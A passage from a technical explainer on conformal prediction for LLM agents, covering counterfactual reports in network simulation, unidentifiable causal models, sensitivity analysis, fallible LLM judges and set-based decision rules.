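This is the stricter kind of guarantee, which KnowNo also uses. The operator can reuse the calibration cases to find the approved setting with the smallest sets and the fewest unnecessary samples. The guarantee still holds because it already covers all the approved settings at once, though reusing calibration cases is normally a mistake.

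If no setting passes, the method returns nothing. These refusals count towards the 95%, so "95% confidence" does not mean that 95% of approved settings are good. Suppose every setting is bad because the simulator is poor. The method then refuses at least 95% of the time, as promised, but any setting it does approve is bad.

The procedure also needs a minimum amount of data. With a 10% target and δ = 5%, even a setting with no misses can pass only if there are at least 29 calibration cases. With 100 settings and the Bonferroni correction, the minimum rises to 73. Each case requires a true counterfactual report, which is very hard to get outside an emulator.

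### Measured coverage

To test the calibrated version, Farzaneh and colleagues randomly split the 300 pairs into 150 for calibration and 150 for testing, using 50 different splits. They compared the calibrated method with always drawing a fixed number of samples, from 1 to 10. The calibrated method's average miss rate stayed close to the target across the targets tested. Drawing a fixed number of samples gives the same miss rate whatever the target, so that rate was either above the target or lower than necessary. When the average set sizes were equal, the calibrated method also drew fewer samples after the first acceptable one.

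These curves are encouraging, but they don't test the guarantee directly. The guarantee limits how often a calibration set leads to a miss rate above ε. The curves show averages over 50 splits, and an average can equal ε even if half of the splits are above it. A direct test would compare the share of splits above ε with δ, but Farzaneh and colleagues do not report which δ they used.

The curves may even be too close to the target. With 150 cases, a 10% target and δ = 5%, a setting can have at most 5.3% misses in calibration, so the average miss rate in testing should be clearly below 10%. In another experiment, the researchers set ε to 0.5 and varied the number of calibration cases from 5 to 100. The average miss rate again seems too close to the target, staying just below 50% throughout. With five cases and δ = 5%, a setting could pass only if it had no misses, and a setting with a true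 miss rate of 45% would have none only 5% of the time. Perhaps δ was much larger than 5%.

The choice of ε = 0.5 also limits what this experiment can show, because it allows half of all sets to contain no acceptable report. An operator would hardly rely on such sets. Larger calibration sets and a more realistic simulator each reduced the number of unnecessary samples, but the researchers measured both effects only at ε = 0.5. The results therefore don't show how many samples the method would need at ε = 0.1, or whether it would often have to refuse.

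The guarantee applies to the report Y, not the network's behaviour Z, so if the agent would have reported that a congested network was healthy, that report is the correct counterfactual. The operator can also look at the simulated measurements, but the calibration does not cover them.

The cases also have to be independent draws from one distribution. GPT-4 edited each prompt without seeing the original episode's outcome, but real operators tend to ask "what if" after a disappointing result, when the network conditions were probably unusual. Such episodes may be harder to reconstruct than the average calibration case, and the 90% would not apply to them.

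A later version of *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?*, which the machine learning conference ICML accepted in 2026, adds a drone navigation task and again reports that the method beats standard baselines. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) continues work on the underlying method by calibrating the distribution that outputs are drawn from, instead of a rule for when to stop drawing them. Applied to an agent, this approach would still depend on the simulator to get from the commands to the report.

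## How far the guarantee rests on the causal model

The method for predicting counterfactual reports depends on a causal model both to produce candidate reports and to label the calibration cases. The candidates come from the simulator and the estimated network conditions, and errors in them lead to extra samples, larger sets or a refusal to answer. The label for each calibration case is the report the operator would really have received, and it has to come from another source. Errors in the labels can make the stated coverage false, and on a physical network, outcome data alone cannot rule them out.

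### When the simulator is wrong

The proof by Farzaneh and colleagues assumes nothing about the simulator's accuracy. A poor simulator causes more misses in calibration, so fewer threshold settings pass the test, and the settings that do pass usually draw more samples. Poor estimates of the network conditions have the same effect.

The number of samples needed for 90% coverage depends on how often a simulated report is acceptable. If each sample independently has a 40% chance of being acceptable, as in the earlier example, five are enough. At 10% it takes 22, and at 1% it takes 230. If the simulator never produces an acceptable report, more samples don't help.

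Farzaneh and colleagues measured the effect with four versions of the simulator, which differed only in how they modelled the radio signal.

| Level | What the simulated signal includes |
|---|---|
| 1 | Loss of strength with distance |
| 2 | Also slow variation, such as a building in the way |
| 3 | Also rapid fading |
| 4 | Also fine-grained updates at the scheduler, as in the emulated "real" network |

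The errors in predicted throughput and delay fell with each level, with most of the drop between the lower levels. GPT-4 also picked the method's report as the closest match more often. With the target miss rate fixed at 50%, the method wasted fewer samples. The researchers measured this excess as the number of samples drawn after the first acceptable report, divided by the number needed to reach it. For example, if the second sample is acceptable and sampling stops after the fifth, the excess is 1.5.

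Some error remained at level 4, even though that simulator behaves exactly like the "real" network, because the method still has to estimate the original conditions from the measurements. GPT-4's preference for the method's reports approached the main experiment's 92% only as the simulator improved. This is hard to reconcile with the main experiment, where the simulator had no rapid fading and so was close to the lower levels.

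All four versions had the same scheduler logic and traffic model, so the experiment shows only the effect of missing radio detail. Leaving out an important cause could do more damage. In *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, Oberst and Sontag (2019) built an example with simulated intensive-care patients who have sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. They learned a causal model and a new treatment policy from 1,000 patient records, but deliberately left out blood sugar and diabetes. According to the model, the new policy would probably have saved a group of patients who had died, about 10% of all the records. For one of these patients, all five sampled counterfactuals ended with the patient going home. But the new policy would have stopped this patient's treatment while their blood sugar was dangerously low. In the full simulator, the new policy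 did worse than the original treatment.

The five samples agreed because they all came from the same mistaken model. With true labels, calibration would have counted such cases as misses. Oberst and Sontag had no such labels and proposed using the counterfactuals only to pick out cases for a doctor to review. This can work even when the model is wrong, since the doctor can look up the patient's blood sugar.

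A replay also assumes that the agent's new commands go only to the simulator. If a misconfiguration sent them to the live network, the agent would change real customers' service during the replay.

### Where the labels come from

Farzaneh and colleagues got their labels by rerunning an emulator with the same random seed, but a physical network produces only one outcome per episode.

Even in a program, reusing the same seed doesn't always reproduce the same conditions. Suppose the edit raises the number of phones from eight to nine. The original episode doesn't specify where the ninth phone would have been, so the program has to generate a position. If it draws all its random numbers from one sequence, the extra phone also shifts the numbers for everything that comes later, and the other eight phones may get different signals. A programmer can prevent this by giving each phone its own sequence,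 but the programmer still chooses the ninth phone's position, and the label depends on that choice.

For a physical network, an operator could take the labels from a detailed simulator. The guarantee then covers what that simulator would have done. Let η be the share of cases in which the simulator's label is not equivalent to the true report. Then

P(set misses the true report) ≤ P(set misses the simulator's label) + η.

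With a 10% target and an η of 20%, the real miss rate could be as high as 30%. If the same simulator supplies both the candidates and the labels, any mistake in it affects both, so measured coverage can be high no matter how badly the simulator describes the network.

Estimating η from experiments on the physical network would help. Experiments can show that a simulator gets the delays under each scheduler wrong. But a simulator can get all those delays right and still give the wrong counterfactual in every case.

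### Two models that no experiment can tell apart

Let A be the scheduler, with 0 for proportional fair and 1 for round robin. Let Z be the result, with 0 for a fast run and 1 for a slow one. The network conditions U are a fair coin toss, independent of the choice of scheduler. Consider two models:

- Model 1: Z = U
- Model 2: Z = U xor A

The operation *xor* gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. The scheduler does not affect the result in model 1, but switching it always reverses the result in model 2.

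| Conditions U | Model 1, proportional fair | Model 1, round robin | Model 2, proportional fair | Model 2, round robin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | fast | fast | fast | slow |
| 1 | slow | slow | slow | fast |

In both models, half of all runs are slow under either scheduler. Even if an engineer chooses each run's scheduler based on earlier results, that run still has a 1/2 chance of being slow, whatever those results were. Any particular sequence of n results therefore has probability 1/2ⁿ in both models, so no number of runs would give evidence for one model over the other.

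Suppose a run with proportional fair scheduling was slow, so A = 0 and Z = 1. Both models imply that U was 1, but round robin would also have been slow in model 1 and would have been fast in model 2. The models disagree in this way for every observed run and every change of scheduler.

An operator who believes model 1 can infer U and return a set containing only the result that actually occurred. This set is always right if model 1 is true and never right if model 2 is true. Calibration with labels from model 1 would show perfect coverage in both cases.

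A more cautious method could return larger sets, but the observed result would not help it. The two models always give opposite counterfactuals, so the number of models in which a set is right equals the number of elements in the set. Because the data look the same under both models, a method's coverage in model 1 plus its coverage in model 2 equals its average set size. Guaranteeing 90% coverage in both therefore requires an average of at least 1.8 elements. An operator can reach 90% coverage with that average size without looking at the run, by returning both results 80% of the time and a random one otherwise.

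Experiments narrow the answer when the schedulers differ on average. Suppose 30% of runs are slow under proportional fair and 10% under round robin. At most 10% of runs can be slow under both, so at least 20% are slow under proportional fair but would be fast under round robin. A run that was slow under proportional fair therefore has a 67% to 100% chance of having been fast under round robin. The chance is 67% if round robin never slows down a run that would have been fast under proportional fair, an assumption called *monotonicity*. Epidemiologists have used this assumption to study the effects of treatments, and Oberst and Sontag point out that data cannot test it.

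An engineer can learn more by measuring the conditions directly. In the coin example, a log of U would remove the uncertainty after one run with round robin. On a real network, logs of phone positions and signal strength would reveal part of U and so reduce the uncertainty.

### Gumbel-max is one choice among many

The same problem arises with more than two outcomes. Oberst and Sontag give an example with four outcomes, which could be a patient's possible next states.

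| State | Probability under the actual treatment | Probability under the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| A | 25% | 0% |
| B | 25% | 25% |
| C | 30% | 25% |
| D | 20% | 50% |

One way to draw a state is to lay the probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1 and pick a random point. Suppose the patient ended up in state B. If the states are in the order A, B, C, D, the point was between 0.25 and 0.50. Under the alternative treatment, that stretch belongs to C, so the counterfactual state is C. With the order A, B, D, C, the same stretch belongs to D. Both orders reproduce all the probabilities in the table, so no experiment can show which is right.

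C is a strange answer because the alternative treatment makes C less likely and leaves B's probability unchanged. Counterfactual stability, the property that Gumbel-max sampling satisfies, rules out C. Gumbel-max gives B with a probability of 77% and D with 23%. But stability doesn't determine the answer either. A mechanism that keeps the original state whenever the probabilities allow it also satisfies stability for these two treatments, and it would give B every time.

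*Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* defends its choice of Gumbel noise mainly by precedent. In 1927, the psychologist Louis Thurstone modelled a decision by adding normally distributed random noise to the value of each option and taking the highest total. For this method to reproduce an LLM's usual probabilities with independent noise, the noise must follow a Gumbel distribution instead. The Gumbel distribution is therefore required only if one chooses to model the LLM's decisions in Thurstone's way.

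Chatzi and colleagues cite Haugh and Singal's objection that stability must be justified separately for each application and sometimes permits counterfactuals it was meant to exclude. In response, Chatzi and colleagues ran additional experiments with an ordinary sampler that lacks stability.

A developer can build Gumbel-max into an agent's sampler, but not into a radio network or a patient. Using it to model either of those requires an assumption about nature that no experiment can confirm.

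### Predicting from what was known beforehand

Some guarantees need much weaker assumptions. Lei and Candès (2020), in *Conformal Inference of Counterfactuals and Individual Treatment Effects*, predict a *potential outcome*, the result a case would have under a given action, whether or not anyone took it. Their method uses only facts known before the action, which for the network could be the time of day, the number of phones and the traffic. Hou, Cai and colleagues build their network error bars on this method.

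If the operator tosses a coin before each run to choose the scheduler, the runs with round robin are a random sample of all runs. Split conformal prediction on these runs gives a valid interval for the delay under round robin, including for runs that used proportional fair. The guarantee holds for any number of calibration runs, even if the model predicts the delay poorly.

The probability of each scheduler can also vary, as long as the operator knows it. Suppose half of all runs are at night, and the operator chooses round robin for 80% of night runs and 20% of daytime runs, at random within each group. The round-robin runs are then mostly from the night, whereas the proportional-fair runs are mostly from the day. To predict how round robin would have done on the proportional-fair runs, the method weights each calibration case by

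(1 − e) / e,

where e is the probability of round robin in those conditions, known as the *propensity score*. A daytime case gets a weight of 4 and a night case a weight of 0.25. For a prediction about all runs, the weight would be 1/e. If e is zero for some conditions, there are no round-robin runs to learn from, and the interval for such a run includes every possible delay.

An LLM agent that draws its actions at random makes this kind of choice in every episode. If the log contains everything the agent read and the probability of each action, e is known. But many of these probabilities are close to 0 or 1. An agent told to use proportional fair might choose round robin one time in 100, which gives a weight of 99. For a new episode with this weight, the calibration weights must total at least 891 before a 90% interval can exclude anything.

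### When nobody randomized

Most records come from people who chose actions for their own reasons or programs that followed their own rules. For such records, Lei and Candès have to assume *strong ignorability*, which means that among cases with the same recorded facts, the choice of action was unrelated to the potential outcomes. They also have to estimate e. Errors in the estimated weights can lower coverage by up to half the average absolute error, when weights are scaled so that the true ones average 1.

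Coverage is also approximately right if the predicted intervals are accurate, even when e is not. The method starts from predicted intervals that are meant to contain 90% of outcomes. It scores each case by how far the outcome falls outside its interval, with a negative score if the outcome falls inside, and then widens the intervals by the weighted 90th percentile of these scores. If the predicted intervals are already right for every kind of case, 90% of the scores for each kind are at or below zero. The weighted percentile is then close to zero whatever the weights, so errors in e hardly change the final intervals.

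With enough data, the method therefore reaches its target if either the estimates of e or the predicted intervals become accurate. Statisticians call this *double robustness*. Unlike the guarantee for randomized experiments, this guarantee holds only in the limit of large samples, and it still requires strong ignorability.

In simulations with 1,000 cases and 10 or 100 recorded facts per case, the method came close to its 95% target in all eight settings. BART, a Bayesian method, did well when the noise was constant but fell short of the target when some cases were noisier than others. Causal Forest and X-learner had low coverage of individual effects, but that comparison is less informative because they produce intervals for average effects among similar cases.

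Valid intervals can still be too wide to support a conclusion. Lei and Candès applied their method to a synthetic dataset based on a large trial of a programme to change students' attitudes to learning. They had to allow a miss rate above 25% before any student's interval contained only beneficial effects. Even at 50%, no student's interval contained only harmful effects.

### Adding the observed outcome brings the assumption back

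Besides the facts recorded before the run, the operator knows that the run was slow, and wants to use that to work out what round robin would have done. Lei and Candès's interval for round robin depends only on facts known beforehand, so the observed delay doesn't narrow it. For someone in a study, Lei and Candès subtract the interval for the missing outcome from the observed outcome to get an interval for the effect, but they don't use the observed outcome to predict the missing one.

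To narrow it further, the operator needs to know the *coupling*, which is how the delays under the two schedulers relate within the same run. The operator can't observe the coupling directly because no experiment shows both delays for one run.

Suppose that, given everything known before a run, the delay under each scheduler is normally distributed with a mean of 20 milliseconds and a standard deviation of 5 milliseconds. In one run, the agent used proportional fair and the delay was 30 milliseconds. The table shows the 90% interval for the delay round robin would have had in that run, for three possible correlations between the two delays.

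| Correlation | 90% interval for round robin |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 25.4 to 32.6 ms |
| 0 | 11.8 to 28.2 ms |
| −0.9 | 7.4 to 14.6 ms |

All three correlations fit the results of every possible experiment equally well. With a correlation of 0.9, round robin would probably have been slow too, while with −0.9 it would have been fast. If the operator assumes 0.9 and the true correlation is 0, intervals calculated this way contain the right delay in only 41% of runs.

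The operator also gets the interval from 11.8 to 28.2 by ignoring the observed delay. This interval has 90% coverage on average over all runs, whatever the correlation. But if the correlation is really 0.9, it contains the right delay for only 36% of runs that took 30 milliseconds. So the weaker assumptions give a true guarantee, but only for an average that includes ordinary runs, which nobody asks about.

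A high positive correlation seems plausible for a network, because the same phones are behind the same walls whichever scheduler is running. An operator who relies on this argument should say that it comes from physics. Better logs would make the correlation matter less. For a run two standard deviations slower than expected, changing the correlation from 0.9 to −0.9 moves the centre of the interval by 18 milliseconds when the unexplained standard deviation is 5 milliseconds. If better logs reduced that standard deviation to 1 millisecond, the same change would move the centre by 3.6 milliseconds.

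### Hidden reasons for past choices

Strong ignorability can fail when the person choosing an action knows something that is missing from the records. Suppose the operator asks for round robin whenever a stadium near the mast is full, but the logs don't include stadium attendance. The round-robin runs will have unusually long delays, and delay intervals based on them will be too high for ordinary evenings. This is called *hidden confounding*, and no one can tell from the records alone whether it is present.

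Farzaneh and colleagues assume that the prompt is independent of the network conditions. This was reasonable in their experiment, because GPT-4 wrote the prompts without seeing the network, but a real operator often types a prompt because of what the network is doing. Wrongly assuming independence can invalidate the coverage of a method that learns potential outcomes from ordinary logs, whereas with true labels it would only make the estimates of the network conditions less accurate.

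A *sensitivity analysis* measures how strong the hidden influence would have to be to change a conclusion. *Sensitivity Analysis of Individual Treatment Effects* (Jin, Ren and Candès, 2021) describes that strength by a number Γ, which is at least 1. Taking the hidden factor into account along with the recorded facts can multiply or divide the odds of choosing an action by at most Γ. If the recorded facts give round robin a 50% chance of being chosen and Γ is 2, learning about the stadium can move that chance to somewhere between 33% and 67%.

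Under this limit, the right weight for each calibration case is unknown but lies between a known minimum and maximum. The method uses the worst combination, giving the minimum weight to cases with low scores and the maximum weight to cases with high scores and to the new case. This raises the threshold.

Take 99 round-robin runs whose recorded facts all give the same chance of round robin, and suppose the operator wants to predict delays for the proportional-fair runs. Each weight then lies between 1/Γ and Γ. The threshold for 90% coverage is the kth smallest score, for the smallest k such that

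(k/Γ) / (k/Γ + (100 − k)Γ) ≥ 0.90.

| Γ | Threshold among the 99 scores |
|---|---|
| 1 (no hidden confounding) | 90th |
| 1.5 | 96th |
| 2 | 98th |
| 3 | 99th |
| 4 | none |

At Γ = 2, one or two unusual runs can determine the width of every interval. Above about Γ = 3.3, the 99 runs are too few to rule out any delay, so the operator would need more data even if the typical run were easy to predict.

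If the propensity score is known and Γ is large enough, the coverage guarantee holds for any number of cases. Jin and colleagues tested the method in simulations designed to be close to the worst case, with Γ up to 5. Its coverage stayed above the target throughout, while an analysis that assumed no confounding fell short. Yin, Shi and colleagues (2022) independently developed an equivalent algorithm in *Conformal Sensitivity Analysis for Individual Treatment Effects*. They also offer ways to judge from the observed data which values of Γ are plausible, though the data can't establish the true value.

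Jin and colleagues also report a *Γ-value* for each person, the smallest Γ at which the interval for that person's effect includes zero. They calculated it for students in a study of a similar programme on attitudes to learning, using 90% intervals. Only 20% of the students had a Γ-value above 1.05, 7.2% had values above 2, and some had values as high as 5. For the 80% with values of 1.05 or below, a hidden influence that changed the odds of taking part by 5% would be enough to explain away any evidence of a benefit.

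If Γ is at most 2, the guarantee is that a randomly chosen student has at most a 10% chance of being wrongly declared to benefit. Only 7.2% of students pass the cutoff, so the guarantee alone doesn't rule out that all of them passed by mistake. Jin and colleagues leave conclusions about selected groups to a companion paper.

Γ also does not constrain the coupling. In the example with the two coin models, the choice of scheduler is independent of the network conditions, so there is no hidden confounding and Γ is 1, yet the models disagree about every counterfactual. An operator who wants to use the observed delay could run a separate sensitivity analysis for the correlation. For the run that took 30 milliseconds, allowing any correlation from 0 to 0.9 gives an interval of about 12 to 33 milliseconds. This is wider than the interval that ignores the observed delay, but it has at least 90% coverage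 for runs with this delay if the true correlation is between 0 and 0.9.

### Using a small randomized sample

An operator who can randomize even a few runs doesn't have to guess Γ. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Counterfactual Inference under Hidden Confounding*, combine a small randomized sample with a larger set of ordinary records. They train a classifier to tell the two kinds of data apart, using both the recorded facts and the outcome. If the classifier gives a case a 75% chance of coming from the randomized sample, the odds are 3 to 1. The method uses these odds to weight the ordinary records so that they resemble the randomized ones. (The sizes of the two samples also affect the odds, but only by a constant factor, which cancels out.)

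This removes the need for strong ignorability, but coverage can fall below target by as much as the average error in the estimated weights. The operator doesn't know this error, and a small randomized sample makes the weights harder to estimate. Chen and colleagues compare their method with split conformal prediction on the randomized cases alone. That approach keeps the full guarantee but tends to give wide intervals, partly because it must train its prediction model on some of the scarce randomized cases.

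The operator can avoid much of this loss by training the prediction model on the ordinary records and keeping all the randomized runs for calibration. Hidden confounding may worsen the model's predictions, but split conformal prediction is valid for any model fixed before calibration.

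## Who decides what counts as correct, and how large the set may be

Every coverage figure depends on an *admission function*, the rule that marks candidate answers as right or wrong. The rule was the bookkeeper's judgment for the invoice firm's payments and a prompt to another LLM in the network experiment. A promise of 90% coverage means that in 90% of cases the set contains an answer the rule accepts.

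The choice of rule matters most for text. Suppose the true report is "Paid €480 to the printers", and a candidate counts as correct if it contains at least 80% of those words in the same order. "Paid €1,480 to the printers" has four of the five words, so it passes even though the amount is wrong. "I sent the printers their March money" is true but has only two of them, so it fails. A check of the bank's records would catch the wrong amount but wouldn't verify the rest of the report. A person can judge the meaning, but this takes time, so developers often use an LLM instead.

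### What a fallible judge does to coverage

Suppose calibration guarantees that the judge accepts at least one member of the set in at least 1 − ε of cases. When a set contains no correct answer, the judge either rejects every member, which happens in at most ε of all cases, or wrongly accepts one. Write η for the share of all cases in which the set has no correct answer and the judge accepts a member anyway. Then

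true coverage ≥ 1 − ε − η.

The opposite mistake, rejecting a correct answer, doesn't lower true coverage. It only makes the sets larger than necessary.

Larger sets give the judge more chances to accept something wrong. If a set holds five wrong candidates and the judge independently accepts each with a probability of 5%, the chance that it accepts at least one is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 22.6%. With 20 wrong candidates, the chance is 64%. If the judge instead accepts either all the wrong candidates or none of them, the chance stays at 5%.

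Using 22.6% for η would reduce a 90% guarantee to 67.4%, but this is too pessimistic, because the 22.6% applies only to sets without a correct answer. Write f for that conditional chance and m for the true miss rate. Sets that have no correct answer and that the judge rejects make up m(1 − f) of all cases, which can be at most ε. Therefore

m ≤ ε / (1 − f).

With ε = 10% and f = 22.6%, the true miss rate is at most 12.9%, a modest loss. With a more lenient judge, at f = 86%, it could be as high as 71%.

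### How often judges accept wrong answers

An f of 86% is realistic. In *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (Mouzouni, 2026), GPT-4.1 judged single answers without seeing the correct ones. The table gives the results for answers GPT-4.1 had written itself. The figures for right answers follow from the other figures Mouzouni reports.

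| Task | Answers truly right | Answers approved | Right answers approved | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 93.6% | 98.6% | 99% | 94% |
| Multiple-choice knowledge (MMLU) | 78.8% | 96.2% | 99% | 86% |
| Film recommendations (BigBench) | 75.2% | 73.6% | 72% | 77% |
| Short programs (HumanEval) | 64.6% | 91.5% | 91% | 93% |

For films and programs, the judge approved wrong answers slightly more often than right ones, so its approval was useless as evidence of correctness. For films, the overall approval rate nearly equalled the true accuracy, so a developer who compared only these two numbers would think the judge was excellent. Asking the judge up to 20 times and taking a majority vote barely changed the approval rate. The maths figure for wrong answers is imprecise because there were only 32. The judge couldn't run any code when assessing the programs.

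As a judge on MMLU, GPT-4.1 approved 86% of its own wrong answers but only 38% of those from the weaker GPT-4.1-nano. The likely reason is that a model that gets a question wrong will often approve the same wrong answer when it acts as the judge. A judge from another company may therefore help, but GPT-4.1 still approved half of Mistral Small's wrong answers and two thirds of Llama 4 Maverick's. All of these models are well behind the best of late 2026, and newer judges may do better.

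### Correcting for the judge's errors

If people check a sample of the answers, an operator can correct the judge's approval rate. Let q₁ be the share of right answers that the judge approves and q₀ the share of wrong answers that it rejects. As *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) sets out, a true accuracy of θ leads to an approval rate of

p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀).

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, solve this for θ, using a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

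θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

A judge might approve 90% of right answers and reject 70% of wrong ones. If half of the answers are right, it approves 60% of them all, and the formula corrects this to 50%. If 90% are right, it approves only 84%, so the uncorrected rate can be either too high or too low.

The correction needs many human labels. With this judge, a true accuracy of 50% and 200 labels split equally between right and wrong answers, the 95% margin of error is about 9 points either way, even if the judge reviews an unlimited number of answers. If people marked 200 random answers instead, the margin would be about 7 points, with no judge needed. Lee and colleagues found that a judge that is equally good on right and wrong answers must be correct at least 85% of the time to beat this method. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better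 of two answers, was good enough, although stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. On an easier benchmark, even GPT-4.1-mini was good enough.

The formula still works if the share of right answers changes after the human check, as long as q₁ and q₀ stay the same. But they can change when the agent does, and the result can then be badly wrong. In Mouzouni's figures for GPT-4.1-nano's MMLU answers, the judge's q₁ is about 96% and its q₀ about 62%. If a firm used those rates to correct the 96.2% approval rate for GPT-4.1, the formula would give an accuracy of just over 100%, while the true figure is 78.8%. A firm therefore has to measure the judge again for each new agent.

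A corrected average also doesn't show which calibration labels are wrong, so the firm can't use it to fix a threshold already set with those labels. But the firm can estimate the true coverage by applying the formula to whole sets, counting a set as approved if the judge accepts any member.

### Certifying an agent by asking it repeatedly

Mouzouni's main proposal is a way to calibrate an agent without access to its internal probabilities, which many vendors don't provide.

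1. Ask the agent each question ten times and group the answers that mean the same thing.
2. Rank the groups by how often they occur, breaking ties at random.
3. For each calibration question, record the rank of the first acceptable answer.
4. Use these ranks as scores in split conformal prediction. If the threshold is 2, the set for a new question holds the two most frequent answers.

The *reliability level* is the number of calibration questions whose most frequent answer is acceptable, divided by n + 1. On GSM8K, GPT-4.1's most frequent answer was right for 474 of 500 questions, which gives 474/501, or 94.6%.

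This is almost the same as the ordinary accuracy of a majority vote. The first version of the paper, from February 2026, called it a lower bound on coverage. But the conformal guarantee applies to a level that the operator chooses before looking at the calibration data, and this one comes from the data. It will be above the true rate nearly half the time. The revision of November 2026 calls it an estimate and adds a lower bound with 95% confidence. These are the results for GPT-4.1:

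| Benchmark | Reliability level | 95% lower bound | Top answer right in test |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 96.8% | 95.3% | 97.6% |
| GSM8K | 94.6% | 92.9% | 95.6% |
| MMLU | 83.4% | 80.6% | 79.8% |
| BigBench films | 75.4% | 68.9% | 76.8% |
| HumanEval | 69.9% | 61.4% | 64.6% |

On MMLU, the test result is below even the lower bound, though chance variation among 500 test questions could explain this.

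Four of the five benchmarks have fixed answers or unit tests. The fifth, TruthfulQA, is a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, and GPT-4.1 decided, without reference answers, which answers were acceptable. The 96.8% is therefore the rate at which GPT-4.1 accepted its own answers. With the same judge, Llama 4 Maverick scored 85.3% and Mistral Small 84.8%. On GSM8K, where a program checks the number, all three models are within two points of each other. GPT-4.1 may be better at TruthfulQA, as it is at MMLU, but we can't tell from these data whether its higher score reflects that or leniency towards its own answers.

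The revision also withdraws the first version's claim that stopping early would halve the number of samples. A stopping rule with a proven error limit needs at least 53 identical answers before it can stop, but the experiments allowed only 20 samples per question.

### Questions the agent never solves

If none of the ten samples is right, no set made from them can contain a right answer. Mouzouni handles this with a flag that means "none of these", similar to the "Can't Answer" label in MiCP. The flag comes last in the ranking. If the agent answers B seven times and C three times, the ranking is B, C, flag. A threshold of 2 gives a set with B and C, and a threshold of 3 adds the flag. As in MiCP, a set that includes the flag also meets the guarantee when none of the samples is right.

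For three of the benchmarks, the threshold was 2:

| Benchmark | No right answer in 20 samples | Set contains a right answer | Guarantee met | Sets with the flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 15.2% | 83.8% | 98.0% | 88.6% |
| BigBench films | 20.8% | 79.2% | 97.6% | 89.6% |
| HumanEval | 26.8% | 70.7% | 96.3% | 72.0% |

The guarantee holds in every row, but the last column shows how weak it is. If the agent gives the same answer ten times, the ranking is that answer followed by the flag, so a threshold of 2 always includes the flag, even on easy questions that the agent gets right. A firm that sent every flagged MMLU question to a person would send 443 out of 500, although the agent's top answer was right for about 80% of all the questions. An agent that always gave the same wrong answer would also meet the guarantee, with a flag in every set.

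Mouzouni reports that, for questions the agent can solve, sets contain a right answer at least 94.9% of the time across 15 combinations of model and benchmark. This helps explain shortfalls afterwards, but it doesn't help users because they can't know in advance which questions the agent can solve.

### Large sets as a warning

A defender of coverage guarantees can reply that a weak agent's large sets at least make its uncertainty visible. Mouzouni contrasts this with an average score of 0.75 from an LLM judge, which could mean good answers and a harsh judge or poor answers and a lenient one. Results on GSM8K give the defence some support, since the average set held 1.00 answers for GPT-4.1 and 1.35 for the weaker GPT-4.1-nano.

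Set size mainly measures how much the agent's answers vary. On MMLU, Mistral Small's sets averaged 1.32 answers and Llama 4 Maverick's averaged 1.12, yet Mistral Small was more reliable, at 77.8% against 66.7%. A set can't hold more distinct answers than the agent has produced, so an agent that repeats one mistake ten times gets a small set. More sampling doesn't solve this. If the agent gives one wrong answer 60% of the time and the right one 40% of the time, extra samples only make it more certain that the wrong answer ranks first.

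The warning also depends on the admission function. A judge that approves nearly everything will usually accept the top answer, which keeps the threshold at 1 and the sets small. Large sets are therefore good evidence of a weak agent, but small sets are evidence of a strong one only if the labels are sound and the agent's mistakes vary between samples.

### Choosing from the set

Even a set with the right answer in it leaves someone to choose. The probability of a right choice is

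P(the set contains the right answer) × P(the person picks it when it is there).

Suppose raising coverage from 90% to 99% makes the sets so long that, when a set contains the right member, people pick it 80% of the time instead of 95%. The share of right choices then falls from 85.5% to 79.2%, even though the guarantee is stronger.

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, studied this trade-off with 2,751 people who classified photographs with the help of prediction sets. When the set contained the right label, people did worse with larger sets. The researchers therefore search for the coverage level at which people choose correctly most often, instead of fixing it at 90% or 95%. People who had to choose from the set were also more accurate than people who could pick a label outside it, even though the first group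 was bound to be wrong whenever the set left out the right label.

This second result probably doesn't apply to the invoice firm. The participants were guessing at a fact, and the classifier's guesses were often better than theirs. The owner knows which invoice the prompt referred to, so the assistant should always offer "none of these".

### Acting on the best worst case

An agent that asks or defers to a person whenever the set has several members, as KnowNo does, ignores how harmful each mistake would be. Sometimes one action is acceptable for every member of the set, so the agent doesn't need to ask. In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025) study a rule for finding such actions, which picks the action whose worst outcome across the set is best.

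One of their examples is about chest X-rays. Suppose the set for a patient contains pneumonia and COVID-19. Their table of utilities, on a scale from 0 to 10, gives:

| Action | If pneumonia | If COVID-19 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Antibiotics | 10 | 3 | 3 |
| Quarantine | 3 | 10 | 3 |
| Further tests | 7 | 8 | 7 |

The rule chooses further tests, although this isn't the best action for either disease. If the set contains the true disease, the utility is at least 7. With 90% coverage, 90% of patients therefore get at least the worst-case utility that the rule calculates for them.

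Kiyani and colleagues prove that this rule is optimal for people who know only the set and want the highest utility they can count on with a given probability, known in finance as the *value at risk*. The lecture notes *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) derive a similar result for coverage that holds at each observation, a stronger guarantee than conformal prediction provides. Kiyani and colleagues also build the set differently. Their method picks an action and a minimum utility, then includes every outcome in which the action reaches that minimum. These outcomes may differ from the most probable ones.

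They compared this method with maximizing expected utility according to the model's probabilities. The expected-utility rule chose no action for over 60% of COVID-19 patients. With a 2% miss rate, the new method reduced this to below 10%, while average utility fell by less than 5%. In a test with film recommendations and a 5% miss rate, it recommended 75% fewer films that the user disliked, but average utility fell by 15%. These results depend on the table of utilities, which the researchers drew up with the help of AI. Someone has to decide how bad each mistake is, as well as which answers are correct.

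### Counting the cases outside the set

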